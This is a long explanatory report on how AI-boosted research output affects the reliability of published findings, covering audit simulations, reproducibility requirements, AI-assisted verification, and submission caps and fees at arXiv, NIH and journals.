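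A backlog of untested hypotheses could make published findings more or less reliable. A laboratory with 50 ideas and room for five experiments can pick the five most likely to be true, which raises the base rate of true hypotheses among those tested. It might instead pick the five that are quickest to test, or run all 50 as small studies with low statistical power. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

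About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safer projects are bad for discovery but could make the literature more reliable, because safe hypotheses are more often true. In the earlier example, raising the base rate of true hypotheses from 10% to 20% lowers the false discovery rate from 36% to 20%.

Other surveys are harder to use as evidence. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training in them, and only 22% of US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. In an OpenAI survey, 98% of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the survey asked 250 people a hypothetical question.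 The 22% and 98% figures are compatible, since a scientist can expect faster discoveries without expecting better papers.

### More papers or better ones?

Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists mostly put the time they save back into research. For a scientist who works 46 weeks a year, saving seven hours a week frees about eight 40-hour weeks. That is enough time to replicate one's own main result with a new sample before publishing it, or to write another small paper. Both count as research, so the finding does not show which of these scientists do.

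Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. This suggests that much of the saving comes in drafting, where, by the earlier arithmetic, equal savings help careless researchers most. But reading can make research more careful, and scientists may use coding agents rather than a chat window for analysis.

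The same study found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. This is somewhat reassuring, and the other answers may also have been checked, since a scientist can check an answer without typing anything. All three authors work for OpenAI, as employees or as a contractor. The scientists had enrolled in a special plan for academics, so they may not be typical users.

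The model by Duede and colleagues predicts that scientists will use the time AI saves them to write more papers and refine each one less. Li's (2026) Chinese news report on the model quotes two outside researchers who disagree about how bad this would be. James Evans, who edits two journals, said that their submissions had increased ninefold and that over 90% of them were AI-generated junk. Joshua Gans, an economist, said that more research might be worth having even if it is less refined. Gans could be right about polish, since a clumsy paper with a correct result is more useful than no paper. His argument is weaker for follow-up experiments, which the model also treats as refinement, because skipping them can leave a false result in print.

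The publication record in the social sciences, described earlier, is still the best evidence of what researchers do in practice. It suggests that AI-assisted authors used most of the time they saved to write more papers and some of it to write better ones, at least as measured by journal rankings.

### Years under pressure

People can believe that AI tools save them time when the tools slow them down. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to treat the seven hours as an impression. Hall adds that Codreanu and colleagues recruited their scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.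 Surveys about AI are also a poor measure of carelessness, since scientists who have stopped checking their work may not know what they are missing.

The experiments with agents have a different gap. The number of false findings that get published depends on how often researchers ask for a compelling result, how often the agent supplies a false one, and how often someone catches it before publication. Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often the agent supplies a false result, using a prompt they wrote. A 98% success rate would matter little if one analysis in a hundred began with such a request, but it would be a serious problem if half did. That share probably depends on what researchers stand to gain, which no experiment here varied.

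An experiment could vary the incentive by paying one group of analysts for each significant finding and another for each finding that held up in new data, and giving half of each group an AI agent. That would test whether AI strengthens the incentive to cut corners or merely makes every kind of work faster. But the experiment would last only days or weeks, while researchers' habits form over a career, shaped by which students get jobs and which projects supervisors praise. The decline in research quality in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation came entirely from that kind of selection, which a trial of the same people over a few weeks cannot detect, however many take part.

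## Random audits and reproducibility requirements

Careless laboratories prosper in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation because other laboratories rarely catch them, and even frequent replication does not stop the decline in research quality. Each replication tests only one finding. In a random audit, experts examine a small, randomly chosen sample of laboratories or papers, in the hope that everyone else will take more care. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) adds audits to the simulation to estimate how many a funder would need and what they would cost.

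### Auditing simulated laboratories

Barnett and colleagues kept the original 100 laboratories, which start with an effort of 75 and a false positive rate of 5%. At regular intervals, auditors randomly pick one laboratory that has at least 50 papers and has never been audited. The auditors can see its actual false positive rate. If that rate is above 5% and in the worst third of all laboratories, the laboratory closes and a copy of a productive one replaces it.

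An audit also leads the audited laboratory to raise its effort by 5 points. Its "parent" and "child" laboratories do the same, because supervisors and former students are assumed to stay in touch and worry that they could be audited next. Raising effort from 75 to 80 lowers the false positive rate from 5% to 4.7% and the number of studies by 1%.

Barnett and colleagues ran each version 500 times and counted the runs that avoided collapse. In a collapse, laboratories fall to the minimum effort and the false positive rate jumps to 67%.

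| Steps between audits | Papers audited | Runs that avoided collapse | Cost per published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.2% | – |
| 150 | 0.59% | 18% | $52 |
| 75 | 1.35% | 71% | $118 |
| 50 | 1.94% | 95% | $169 |

One laboratory closes and another opens at every step, so an audit every 50 steps reaches only about one laboratory in 50 over its lifetime. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds about 94,000 papers a year, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of them would cost $15.9 million.

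The estimate of $169 per published paper may be ten times too high. Its stated assumption is that one auditor, on a salary of $105,000, would spend a month on every ten papers. That works out at $875 per audited paper, or about $17 per published paper. The $169 figure matches a month of work on each audited paper. Both $17 and $169 are tiny compared with the roughly $300,000 that the NIH spends per paper, according to the Institute for Progress' *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025).

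### What drives the result

Barnett and colleagues also changed one setting at a time in the version that audits 1.35% of papers.

| Change | Runs that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Nobody raises their effort after an audit | 0.4% |
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 9% |
| No laboratory closes | 90% |
| Auditors miscount false positives by up to about 20% | 76% |
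| Laboratories become eligible at 25 papers instead of 50 | 40% |
| Every laboratory starts with an effort of 50 instead of 75 | 0% |

The benefit of audits depends almost entirely on the assumed rise in effort. Closing bad laboratories does very little by itself, because a copy of a productive laboratory, often a careless one, replaces each closed laboratory. Audits worked better when no laboratory closed, probably because an audited laboratory that survives keeps its higher effort.

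A small rise in effort works better than a large one because the simulation still rewards output. Under its formulas, a laboratory that raises its effort from 75 to 85 gets about 6% fewer positive results, so others copy it less often. A one-point rise reduces positive results by only 0.6%.

The behaviour of the audited laboratory's relatives also matters. Runs avoided collapse 43% of the time when only the relatives raised their effort, and 5% of the time when only the audited laboratory did. These figures contradict the paper's text, which describes the audited laboratory's own increase as more important. The paper gives no evidence that a real audit would make a former student's laboratory more careful.

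The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the audits never prevented collapse from an effort of 50. That effort gives a false positive rate of 7.3%, not much worse than the conventional 5%. The reward for lowering effort grows as effort falls. A laboratory that lowers its effort by one point gains about 1.1% more positive results at an effort of 50, compared with 0.6% at 75. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real science may already be in this position and might need far more audits than they tested.

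It is also unrealistic to assume that auditors can see a laboratory's true false positive rate. Random miscounting did no harm in the simulation, but real auditors might make the same mistake repeatedly, for instance by trusting false findings that come with tidy records. Barnett and colleagues therefore ran another version in which auditors look for visible mistakes, such as a contaminated cell line, and these mistakes appear in a quarter of the papers with a false positive. An audit takes place only every 200 steps, which should cover a little under 0.5% of papers. Each audit raises effort by 1 point in the audited laboratory and by half a point in its relatives.

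About 53% of these runs avoided collapse. On average, audits reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, though the ranges across individual runs overlap (12.3 to 41.5 without audits, 4.2 to 34.9 with them).

These figures must count studies with negative results as papers, since even the careful laboratories at the start have a false discovery rate of 36%. Laboratories also find about 8 true effects in every 100 studies, so the share of positive results that are false falls from roughly 79% to 61%. For anyone who reads only the positive results, the improvement is smaller than in these figures.

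### More papers, the same number of audits

If AI tools raise output by half and a funder runs the same number of audits, coverage falls from 1.94% to 1.94 ÷ 1.5 = 1.29%, below the 1.35% that prevented collapse in 71% of runs. The figures below are a rough extrapolation, and the last column is a linear interpolation between the published results.

| Output | Coverage with a fixed number of audits | Runs that would avoid collapse |
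|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 1.94% | 95% |
| Up by half | 1.29% | about 67% |
| Doubled | 0.97% | about 45% |

Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, so the bottom row is not far-fetched, at least for preprints.

The extrapolation is rough, partly because the effect of audits in the simulation depends on the share of laboratories they reach. If existing laboratories each write 50% more papers, the same number of audits still reaches the same share of laboratories, though auditors have more to read. If the extra papers come from new laboratories, that share falls. The calculation also ignores the possibility that AI increases the rewards for carelessness or makes audits quicker. A funder could restore the original coverage by paying for 50% more audits, which would raise the NIH's bill from $15.9 million to about $24 million.

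You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe a similar squeeze in peer review. In their model, the share of claims that reviewers can properly check is

*q* = *B* ÷ (*R* × *C*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *B* is the reviewers' capacity, *R* is the number of claims, and *C* is the cost of a decisive check. If the number of claims grows by half, *q* falls by a third unless each check also becomes a third cheaper. Authors divide their effort between getting a claim right and making it look right. The payoff from appearances is proportional to 1 − *q*, so authors care less about the truth when reviewers check fewer claims.

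You and colleagues recommend random audits of accepted papers and argue that even a small audit rate would weaken the incentive to polish fragile results. Their equation gives little support for this, because raising *q* from 0 to 2% reduces the payoff from appearances by only 2%. Rare audits need a large penalty to deter authors. If auditors examine 1.94% of papers and spot a quarter of the false findings, an author who publishes one has about a 1 in 200 chance of being caught. The penalty would have to outweigh the benefit of more than 200 such papers. You and colleagues suggest publishing audit results as addenda, so that the process is corrective rather than punitive. Scientists would find this easier to accept, but it would also deter them less.

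The simulation by Barnett and colleagues leaves out general deterrence, since audits in it do not affect laboratories with no connection to an audited one. In a blog post, Barnett compares audits with random breath tests, which greatly reduced road deaths. Drivers, however, face a serious penalty and a test that gives a clear result within minutes. In a comment on the post, Peter van den Besselaar, who led the reanalysis of Australia's funding formula, questions whether the problem exists, citing research that found individual scientists' publication rates have not increased in a century.

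### Audits that have taken place

In 2014 Science Foundation Ireland, then a national research funder, announced plans for audits similar to those in the simulation. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *External audits to control misconduct*, the foundation hired consulting firms to check how universities handled misconduct and to examine some randomly chosen projects in detail, including how researchers had recorded and analysed their data. John Ioannidis, who wrote *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, doubted that the sample would be large enough to make a difference.

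The audits became gentler. Science Foundation Ireland's *Research Integrity* describes reviews of universities' policies and a "data provenance review", in which outside experts spend part of a project's mid-term review on the history of one dataset. Researchers know about it in advance, and University College Cork's *Data Provenance (SFI)* tells them what to put in their slides, such as their team's training and how they back up their files. Science Foundation Ireland credits the reviews with raising awareness of good data management, but gives no figures on the problems they found or on whether research improved.

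*Effectiveness of data auditing as a tool to reinforce good research data* (Lau, Lee and Ali, 2021) examines the effect of audits at a medical school in Singapore. An auditor picked projects at random, gave each laboratory two weeks' notice, and checked whether it had named its data files properly and uploaded them to the school's repository. Heads of 25 laboratories answered 12 questions before and after the audit, and their answers became more favourable overall. They said that they knew more about managing data and followed their plans more closely.

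Lau and colleagues also tracked how much data five audited laboratories and five others uploaded over 16 weeks. They found no significant difference, and the audited laboratories generally uploaded less. A comparison this small could easily miss a real improvement, and a laboratory might have had little new data to upload. Still, it is one of the few direct tests of the assumption behind the simulation, and it did not detect a difference in uploads to match the change in what people said.

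Auditors also need to know the field. Kurreck, Castaños-Vélez and colleagues tried several kinds of audit in a Berlin neuroscience department with about 100 staff and students (*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, 2020). External auditors who certified the department's quality management had no training in preclinical research and missed problems specific to it. Audits by scientists from another institute who knew the methods looked more promising. But the groups took part voluntarily, and Kurreck and colleagues judged success largely by whether staff accepted the audits and found them useful. Scientists may also need training in auditing. *Addressing researcher fraud* warns that academics without auditing experience tend to produce something closer to peer review than to an examination of records.

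China's programme is larger and stricter. Liu (2022), in *An External Regulatory Perspective on Research Integrity*, reports that five national bodies launched annual random inspections of state-funded projects in 2020, after a pilot in 2019. Inspectors arrive unannounced and do not ask for prepared reports. They check whether a project did what its contract promised, how it spent its money and whether its institution has proper controls. A project could pass all these checks and still produce a false finding. In 2026 the science ministry also warned universities that they could face sanctions for concealing misconduct and said it would publish the results of investigations as a deterrent. Critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* (2026) said this did not address the causes of misconduct.

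*Policing Research Misconduct* (2015) reports that routine US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audits of clinical trials between 1977 and 1990 uncovered flaws in 10% to 20% of studies and serious misconduct in about 2%. At a Brazilian hospital, 11 of the 15 audits an integrity committee completed in one year raised issues of some kind, according to *Proceedings from the V Brazilian Meeting on Research Integrity*.

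Readers of a paper may never learn about problems that inspectors found in the research. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, examined FDA inspection reports from 1998 to 2013 and identified 57 trials with violations in the agency's most serious category, as HealthDay's *Research Misconduct ID'd by FDA Often Unreported in Literature* (2015) describes. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) found that only three of the 78 articles based on these trials mentioned the violations, and that no journal later published a correction or retraction that acknowledged them. An audit programme would therefore have to send its findings to journals, and journals would have to act on them.

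### Should audits be random?

An auditor could instead concentrate on influential or suspicious papers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated when it is worth repeating a biomedical study from scratch. It assumed that a replication costs about $75,000, a quarter of the original paper's cost, and that its main benefit is stopping other scientists from building on a false result.

| Paper, three years after publication | Citations expected over 15 years | Chance that a replication overturns it | Return compared with funding new research |
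|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 11% | 0.16 |
| Influential and slightly doubtful | 200 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Very influential and doubtful | 600 | 33% | 7.77 |

The Institute for Progress estimates that about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers the NIH funds each year would be worth replicating, at a total cost of $675 million. By this estimate, replicating typical papers would waste most of the money. Replication is much more expensive than auditing because it means redoing the experiments, whereas the auditors Barnett and colleagues imagine would only examine records.

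The calculation does not count any effect on scientists whose work nobody replicates. Targeted checks may have less of this effect, because an author of obscure papers would know that nobody was likely to check them. A funder could select some papers at random and add others that seem risky. Nee and colleagues suggest that publishing platforms could look more closely at the origins of work from new or unusually prolific submitters, as long as they watch for bias against particular countries and institutions and let authors appeal to a person.

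Random audits would also measure reliability, which targeted audits cannot do because they select unusual papers. Good Science Project's *Scientific Quality* proposes that funders regularly replicate a random sample of the studies they pay for. In an earlier example, the share of accepted papers with a serious error rose from 15% to 32% while acceptance rates barely changed. If auditors could recognise such errors, a random sample of 200 papers a year would estimate a 15% rate to within about 5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect such a rise.

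### Requiring data and code

An auditor can work much faster if the data and code are already available. Some journals ask authors only to share them on request, which often fails. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) summarises a test by Stodden and colleagues of 204 papers published under such a policy. They obtained the materials for 44% of the papers and reproduced the findings of 26%. Other journals only encourage sharing. *The state of play of reproducibility in Statistics* (2022) examined seven leading statistics journals and found that most used words such as "encourage" or "should" without requiring it.

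The journal *Management Science* required data and code disclosure for papers submitted from June 2019. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) randomly sampled 120 of the journal's articles from 2015 to 2018 and found that none had data and code on its server. After the rule, according to *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025), reviewers could fully or largely reproduce 95% of the studies whose data they could access. The share falls to 68% when studies with inaccessible data count as failures, which implies that reviewers could not get the data for more than a quarter of all the studies.

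The 68% is the fairer figure to compare with the 26% from the test of sharing on request, since both include papers with missing materials. But the two studies cover different fields and may have allowed different amounts of troubleshooting, so the gap does not isolate the rule's effect.

Rules still vary widely between journals in the same field. *Marketing Science* has required data and code since 2013, while the *Journal of Marketing Research* had no archive until July 2023 and *Information Systems Research* still has no policy. Researchers who want to recheck published work tend to choose journals that post these files. The 2026 study of business research, for example, left out journals that did not.

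Some journals go further and employ a data editor to check the files before publication, as the American Economic Association's journals have done since 2019. The data editor's staff run the authors' code on their own computers, compare the output with the numbers in the paper, and ask the authors to fix any discrepancies. This catches missing files and copying errors while the authors still have a strong reason to respond, but it requires paid staff, and authors have to spend time preparing their files. When the data are confidential, as in many medical studies, *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* suggests giving reviewers private access or sharing artificial data with the same structure.

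Preparing files also adds work to every paper, however small, so by the reasoning of Tiokhin and colleagues it might discourage researchers from splitting their work into many small papers, at least until AI tools prepare the files.

### Can AI make checking routine?

Once a journal has the original data and code, an AI agent can do much of the data editor's work. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues described earlier, two coding agents matched the published numbers when they had the original code. A journal could then rerun the analysis in every paper that comes with data and code, instead of a random sample. The Institute for Progress points out that these checks would cover only a small, though growing, share of the biomedical research that needs checking, because agents cannot repeat a laboratory experiment.

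AI reviewers do much worse when they judge claims rather than rerun code. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-generated papers by Chen and colleagues, which found that 21.2% of the claims were fabricated and that AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabrications. In 100 such claims, the reviewers would catch about 3 of the 21 fabricated ones. Even if they never rejected a genuine claim, nearly 19% of the claims they approved would be fabricated.

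*VeriLoop* proposes checking a project's files. Ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time, first tries to trace each number in a manuscript back to a saved result. An AI auditor that can read the files but not change them then looks for problems the software cannot detect, such as a wrong statistical formula. A second AI model checks intermediate results before the research continues. The developers tested the system on only 16 sets of project files, so the paper is better evidence of how an audit could work than of how many errors one would catch in practice.

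You and colleagues similarly want AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, rather than scores or imitation reviews. If a machine-learning paper reports a half-point improvement on a standard test, an AI could rerun the experiment from different random starting points and show how much the result varies. They also cite a 2024 conference trial in which authors could satisfy an AI assistant that checked their compliance with a checklist by inventing justifications, whereas a program that reruns the experiment would be harder to fool.

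People still have to investigate the discrepancies that the software finds. Nee and colleagues argue that grants should budget for verification, covering independent code review, replication and expert reading of figures, as well as for staff and computing. Otherwise researchers bear the cost of these checks themselves while their careers depend on publishing.

### Errors that survive a rerun

In the earlier example, a team tested 1,000 unrelated pairs of variables from a health survey and got about 50 false findings. All 50 are reproducible, so they would pass a data editor's check. Reproducibility requirements would have little effect on mass-produced papers from public databases, and might make them look more trustworthy.

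Checks that try alternative analyses catch more problems than simply rerunning the original analysis. The Institute for Progress cites 110 reports in which researchers reran the analyses in published studies and tested whether the results held under reasonable changes to the method. About 3.5% of the papers' conclusions failed completely and another 16.5% became substantially weaker. In the SCORE programme, about half of the social and behavioural papers failed when researchers tested their claims with new evidence. The samples differ, and replications sometimes fail for innocent reasons, but the gap suggests that many unreliable findings would pass a thorough reanalysis of the original data.

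Preregistration addresses the problem at an earlier stage. A team that has to name one pair of variables in advance has a 5% chance of a false positive instead of 50 chances to write a paper. But somebody has to compare the paper with the plan. Barnett and colleagues cite a project that did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 58 reported different outcomes from those in their protocols. AI could make this comparison much less work, and *Addressing researcher fraud* treats it as one of the main goals of an audit.

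Preregistration is weaker when the data already exist, because authors can run all 1,000 tests on the survey and then register a pair that gave a significant result. New survey data come out every two years, so editors could require authors to register a prediction before the next release and test it on those data. A false association has about a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so one or two of the 50 false findings would pass this test.

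In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect their data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Suppose researchers used registered reports for all 1,000 hypotheses in the standard example, of which 100 are true. Readers would see 125 positive results, of which 45 are false, and 875 negative results, of which 855 are correct. About 93% of all the published results would be right, compared with 64% when journals publish only the positive ones. The false discovery rate would still be 36%, but readers could see how many hypotheses had failed and better judge how far to trust a positive result.

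Registered reports also avoid a problem in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, in which rewarding negative results led scientists to run tiny studies. Reviewers can reject a study as too small before it starts. But they have to review both the plan and the finished paper, and editors already struggle to find reviewers. Registered reports also do not suit exploratory work, where researchers cannot say in advance what they will look for.

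Correcting for multiple tests reduces false findings but also loses true ones. The table shows two corrections applied to the same 1,000 hypotheses, assuming two-sided tests with 80% power at the usual threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is meant to keep the false discovery rate below 5%. It is the less strict version of the method that Suchak and colleagues used on the depression papers. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests.

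| Method | Threshold for significance | True positives | False positives | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 0.2% | 39 | 2 | 4.5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.005% | 10 | fewer than 1 | 0.4% |

Researchers would need about three times as many participants to restore 80% power under the Bonferroni method. Researchers who use public survey data cannot recruit more people, so they will miss many real effects.

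Both corrections require a full count of the tests, which a paper's code does not provide if the authors submit only the analysis that worked. The organisation that runs a public database could obtain the count by asking users to log each hypothesis before they download the variables. People could still bypass the log by sharing copies of the data, and a log would not help with associations that are statistically solid but misleading. In the earlier example of vitamin D and depression, no significance threshold would have shown that researchers needed to adjust for diet.

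## Submission limits, fees and new ways of judging researchers

Audits and data requirements add work for the people who check papers. Some organisations that cannot find enough checkers now limit how much each researcher can submit, or charge for submissions. Universities and funders can also reduce what researchers gain by submitting more.

### Caps on papers and grant applications

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month, in every field, with no more than three in progress at once. According to Boboris, volunteer moderators used to restrain the few people who wrote far more than seemed possible for one author, but AI tools have made it unclear how much one author can write. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions generated almost 9,000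 support tickets for staff and moderators.

arXiv also objects to papers with very little content and to authors who slice one project into several papers, according to a Chinese news report by 闻 (2026). Submissions to its main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. The cap nevertheless covers all categories. A rejected paper uses up one of the month's two places, because moderators have already spent time on it.

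A paper counts only towards the cap of the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having co-authors take turns to submit, and a paper mill could do the same.

Times Higher Education reports a record number of submissions in October, the first month under the cap. The total was 4% higher than September's, but October is a day longer, so submissions per day rose 1%. At the growth rate of the previous two years, they would have risen by about 3%. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell.

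A large effect would be surprising, because the cap allows 24 papers a year. A researcher who used to write two a year could write twelve times as many without exceeding it, as long as they spread them out.

The NIH has a similar limit. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project), including those who lead a project jointly. Training and conference grants are exempt. NIH (2025) reports evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. But only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), so the limit prevents extreme cases and does little to reduce the current workload.

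Lawford lists several journals with caps of their own, and the ICLR conference has announced limits per author for 2027.

| Organisation | Limit | Whose allowance a submission uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers a month | The person who submits |
| NIH | 6 applications a year | Each principal investigator |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | An annual quota, from July 2026 | Authors, under a formula for shared papers |
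| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | 3 papers a year, with no more than 2 desk rejections, from January 2027 | Every listed author |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 new papers in 24 months | Each author |

The machine-learning journal acted after its submissions tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two.

Other preprint servers have restricted topics or types of paper. Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, writes that the server, which serves the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI itself for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators. The Decoder reports that in autumn 2025 arXiv began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before it would post them. That reduces the work of arXiv's moderators but relies on journals and conferences,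 which are also short of reviewers.

### Quotas compared with fees

A journal could charge for submissions instead of capping them. Lawford compares fees and caps in a model where both produce the same number of papers to review.

A quota works by making authors choose. If an author has five manuscripts and may send two, sending a weak one means holding back a better one. The editor does not need to judge quality or detect AI, because the author does the sorting. If the values of an author's *M* manuscripts are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the best *K* have an average value of

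1 − (*K* + 1) ÷ [2(*M* + 1)]

If an author can submit only two of five manuscripts and picks the best, their average quality is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the author submits all five. If AI doubles the number of manuscripts to ten, the average rises to 0.86 and reviewers have no extra work.

The effect of a submission fee depends on what authors think each manuscript is worth. Suppose three authors each have five manuscripts, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fee is 0.6 on the same scale. Each author submits the manuscripts they think are worth more than the fee costs them.

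| Author | Sends under a quota of two | Sends under a fee of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every manuscript correctly | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Overrates every manuscript by 40% | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Finds the fee 40% harder to pay | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average value of the six papers reviewed | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The fee does worse than the quota because it gives extra reviews to overconfident authors and takes them from poorer ones. In a survey Lawford cites from a large computer science conference, the median author put their paper's chance of acceptance at 70%, when the real rate was about 25%. The quota only requires authors to rank their own manuscripts correctly, which they seem to do fairly well. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

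The example favours the quota because all three authors have equally good manuscripts. Suppose instead that two authors judge their work correctly and find the fee equally easy to pay, but differ in the quality of their manuscripts. One has manuscripts worth 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other has manuscripts worth 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A fee of 0.6 brings in three papers from the first author and one from the second, with an average value of 0.80. A quota of two papers per author brings in the best two from each, with an average of 0.74, because it excludes the stronger author's third paper.

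Lawford's result weighs these two effects against each other. In the simplest version, where authors differ only in how hard they find it to pay, the quota gives reviewers better papers on average if

(standard deviation of the burden ÷ its mean)² ≥ *K* ÷ [(*M* − *K*)(*M* + 1)]

With two places and five manuscripts, the burden has to vary by at least 33% of its mean. With ten manuscripts, 15% is enough. The burden probably differs by much more than either figure between a well-funded laboratory and an unfunded scholar.

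A fee can also exclude some authors entirely. As authors write more manuscripts, the journal has to raise the fee to keep the number of submissions constant. Suppose half of the authors find the fee easy to pay and the others find it at least one and a half times as burdensome. Once each author has 12 manuscripts, the journal must charge two thirds of the value of the best possible paper to keep submissions to an average of two per author. For the second group, the burden of that fee equals or exceeds the value of even the best paper, so they submit nothing. This assumes that a paper's value has a ceiling; without one, poorer authors would still occasionally submit an exceptional paper.

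In this model, a paper's "value" is whatever makes its author want to publish it, which may not be its reliability. An author may rank a surprising false result above a dull correct one, because journals do too. A cap that makes each submission matter more could even strengthen that preference, as in Higginson and Munafò's model of committees that judge people on a few papers. Lawford also takes the manuscripts as given, so the model does not show whether authors allowed fewer submissions would take more care over each study.

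### Where rejected and deterred papers go

*The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveys the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. Of these, 113 charge for submission, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. Among the 66 journals that Fourie could compare with a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee in the same currency and one had lowered it.

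In Fourie's model, fees discourage submissions, and so do long waits, because authors may send a paper to only one journal at a time. A journal that takes a year to decide can therefore control its queue with a lower fee than a faster journal. This implies that if AI sped up a journal's decisions, speculative submissions would become more attractive unless the journal raised its fee.

Fees at a few journals may not reduce the total amount of reviewing, because an author deterred by the top journal's fee can start at the second, where other reviewers do the work. Caps have the same weakness, since an author who reaches the limit at one journal can submit to another. Fees reduce the total only if some authors give up sooner or choose journals that need fewer reports. If half of rejected authors try another journal each time, up to five journals in total, the average paper goes through 1.94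 submissions. If all of them continue, it can go through five.

The timing of a fee also affects whether it discourages submissions that are unlikely to be accepted. Many open-access journals charge authors only after accepting a paper. Fourie points out that a charge on acceptance adds no fixed cost to a submission, so it does little to discourage such attempts. An author with a 5% chance of acceptance pays an upfront fee every time, but pays a charge on acceptance once in twenty submissions on average.

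Journals could use the fees to pay reviewers. If a journal charges $143, sends half of its submissions to reviewers and gets three reports on each, it has about $95 per report. Only ten of the 500 journals report paying reviewers in any form. A survey of fees cannot show whether payment would produce more reports or more careful ones.

Lawford also cites Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), who use a model to derive the best combination of fees and reviewing capacity for a journal as AI increases submissions. Journals have begun to combine fees with caps. *California Management Review* introduced submission fees in September 2026 after finding that its caps were not enough.

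A submission fee favors papers whose authors most want to submit them. Someone who needs one more paper to keep a job, or whose university pays a large bonus, may be more eager to submit than a careful scientist with a secure post. A fee of $143 is also small compared with the cash rewards described earlier.

### Who loses from caps and fees

Critics of arXiv's cap argue that it restricts the wrong people. Avasthi (2026) cites a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. Thomas Dietterich, arXiv's editorial adviser, attributes much of the strain to a fairly small share of authors. Avasthi argues that arXiv should target those authors and give faster treatment to papers that come with their data, code and a record of how the work was done.

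In most of Avasthi's examples, the limit would delay a paper by only a few weeks. The laboratory can post two papers in October and the third in November, or ask a co-author to submit the third. A more serious complaint is that a wrongly rejected paper still uses up a place, particularly for researchers who work alone and so have no co-author with a spare place.

Rules that count every listed author are harder to evade, but they affect large groups more. Suppose a professor supervises ten students who each write one paper a year for the same journal. Under a limit of three papers per listed author, seven of the students would have to submit to another journal or leave the professor's name off. Leaving it off would be dishonest if the professor had contributed a lot, but if the professor had contributed little, the limit would have discouraged an undeserved authorship. Lawford suggests formulas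 that split the charge for a paper among its authors, since charging each of them in full may discourage collaboration.

Fees hurt poorer institutions more than caps do. Fourie cites a 2023 study finding that submission fees leave accounting and finance researchers with fewer resources a narrower choice of journals. Of the 500 economics journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries, and 18 have a student rate. Because waivers bring in some authors whom the fee had excluded, a journal must charge the others more to keep the same number of submissions.

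### Disclosure rules and suspensions

Journals have also asked authors to disclose their use of AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE asks authors who use one to state which tool they used and how, normally in the methods section. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, following the customs of their field, and holds each author responsible for everything in the paper.

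Editors cannot easily enforce such rules, because usually only the authors know how they wrote a paper. Almost none disclose AI use, as He and Bu found, and a detector that relies on vocabulary would wrongly flag some people, so authors who stay silent take little risk. Even with full disclosure, editors would not know from that whether the findings were right.

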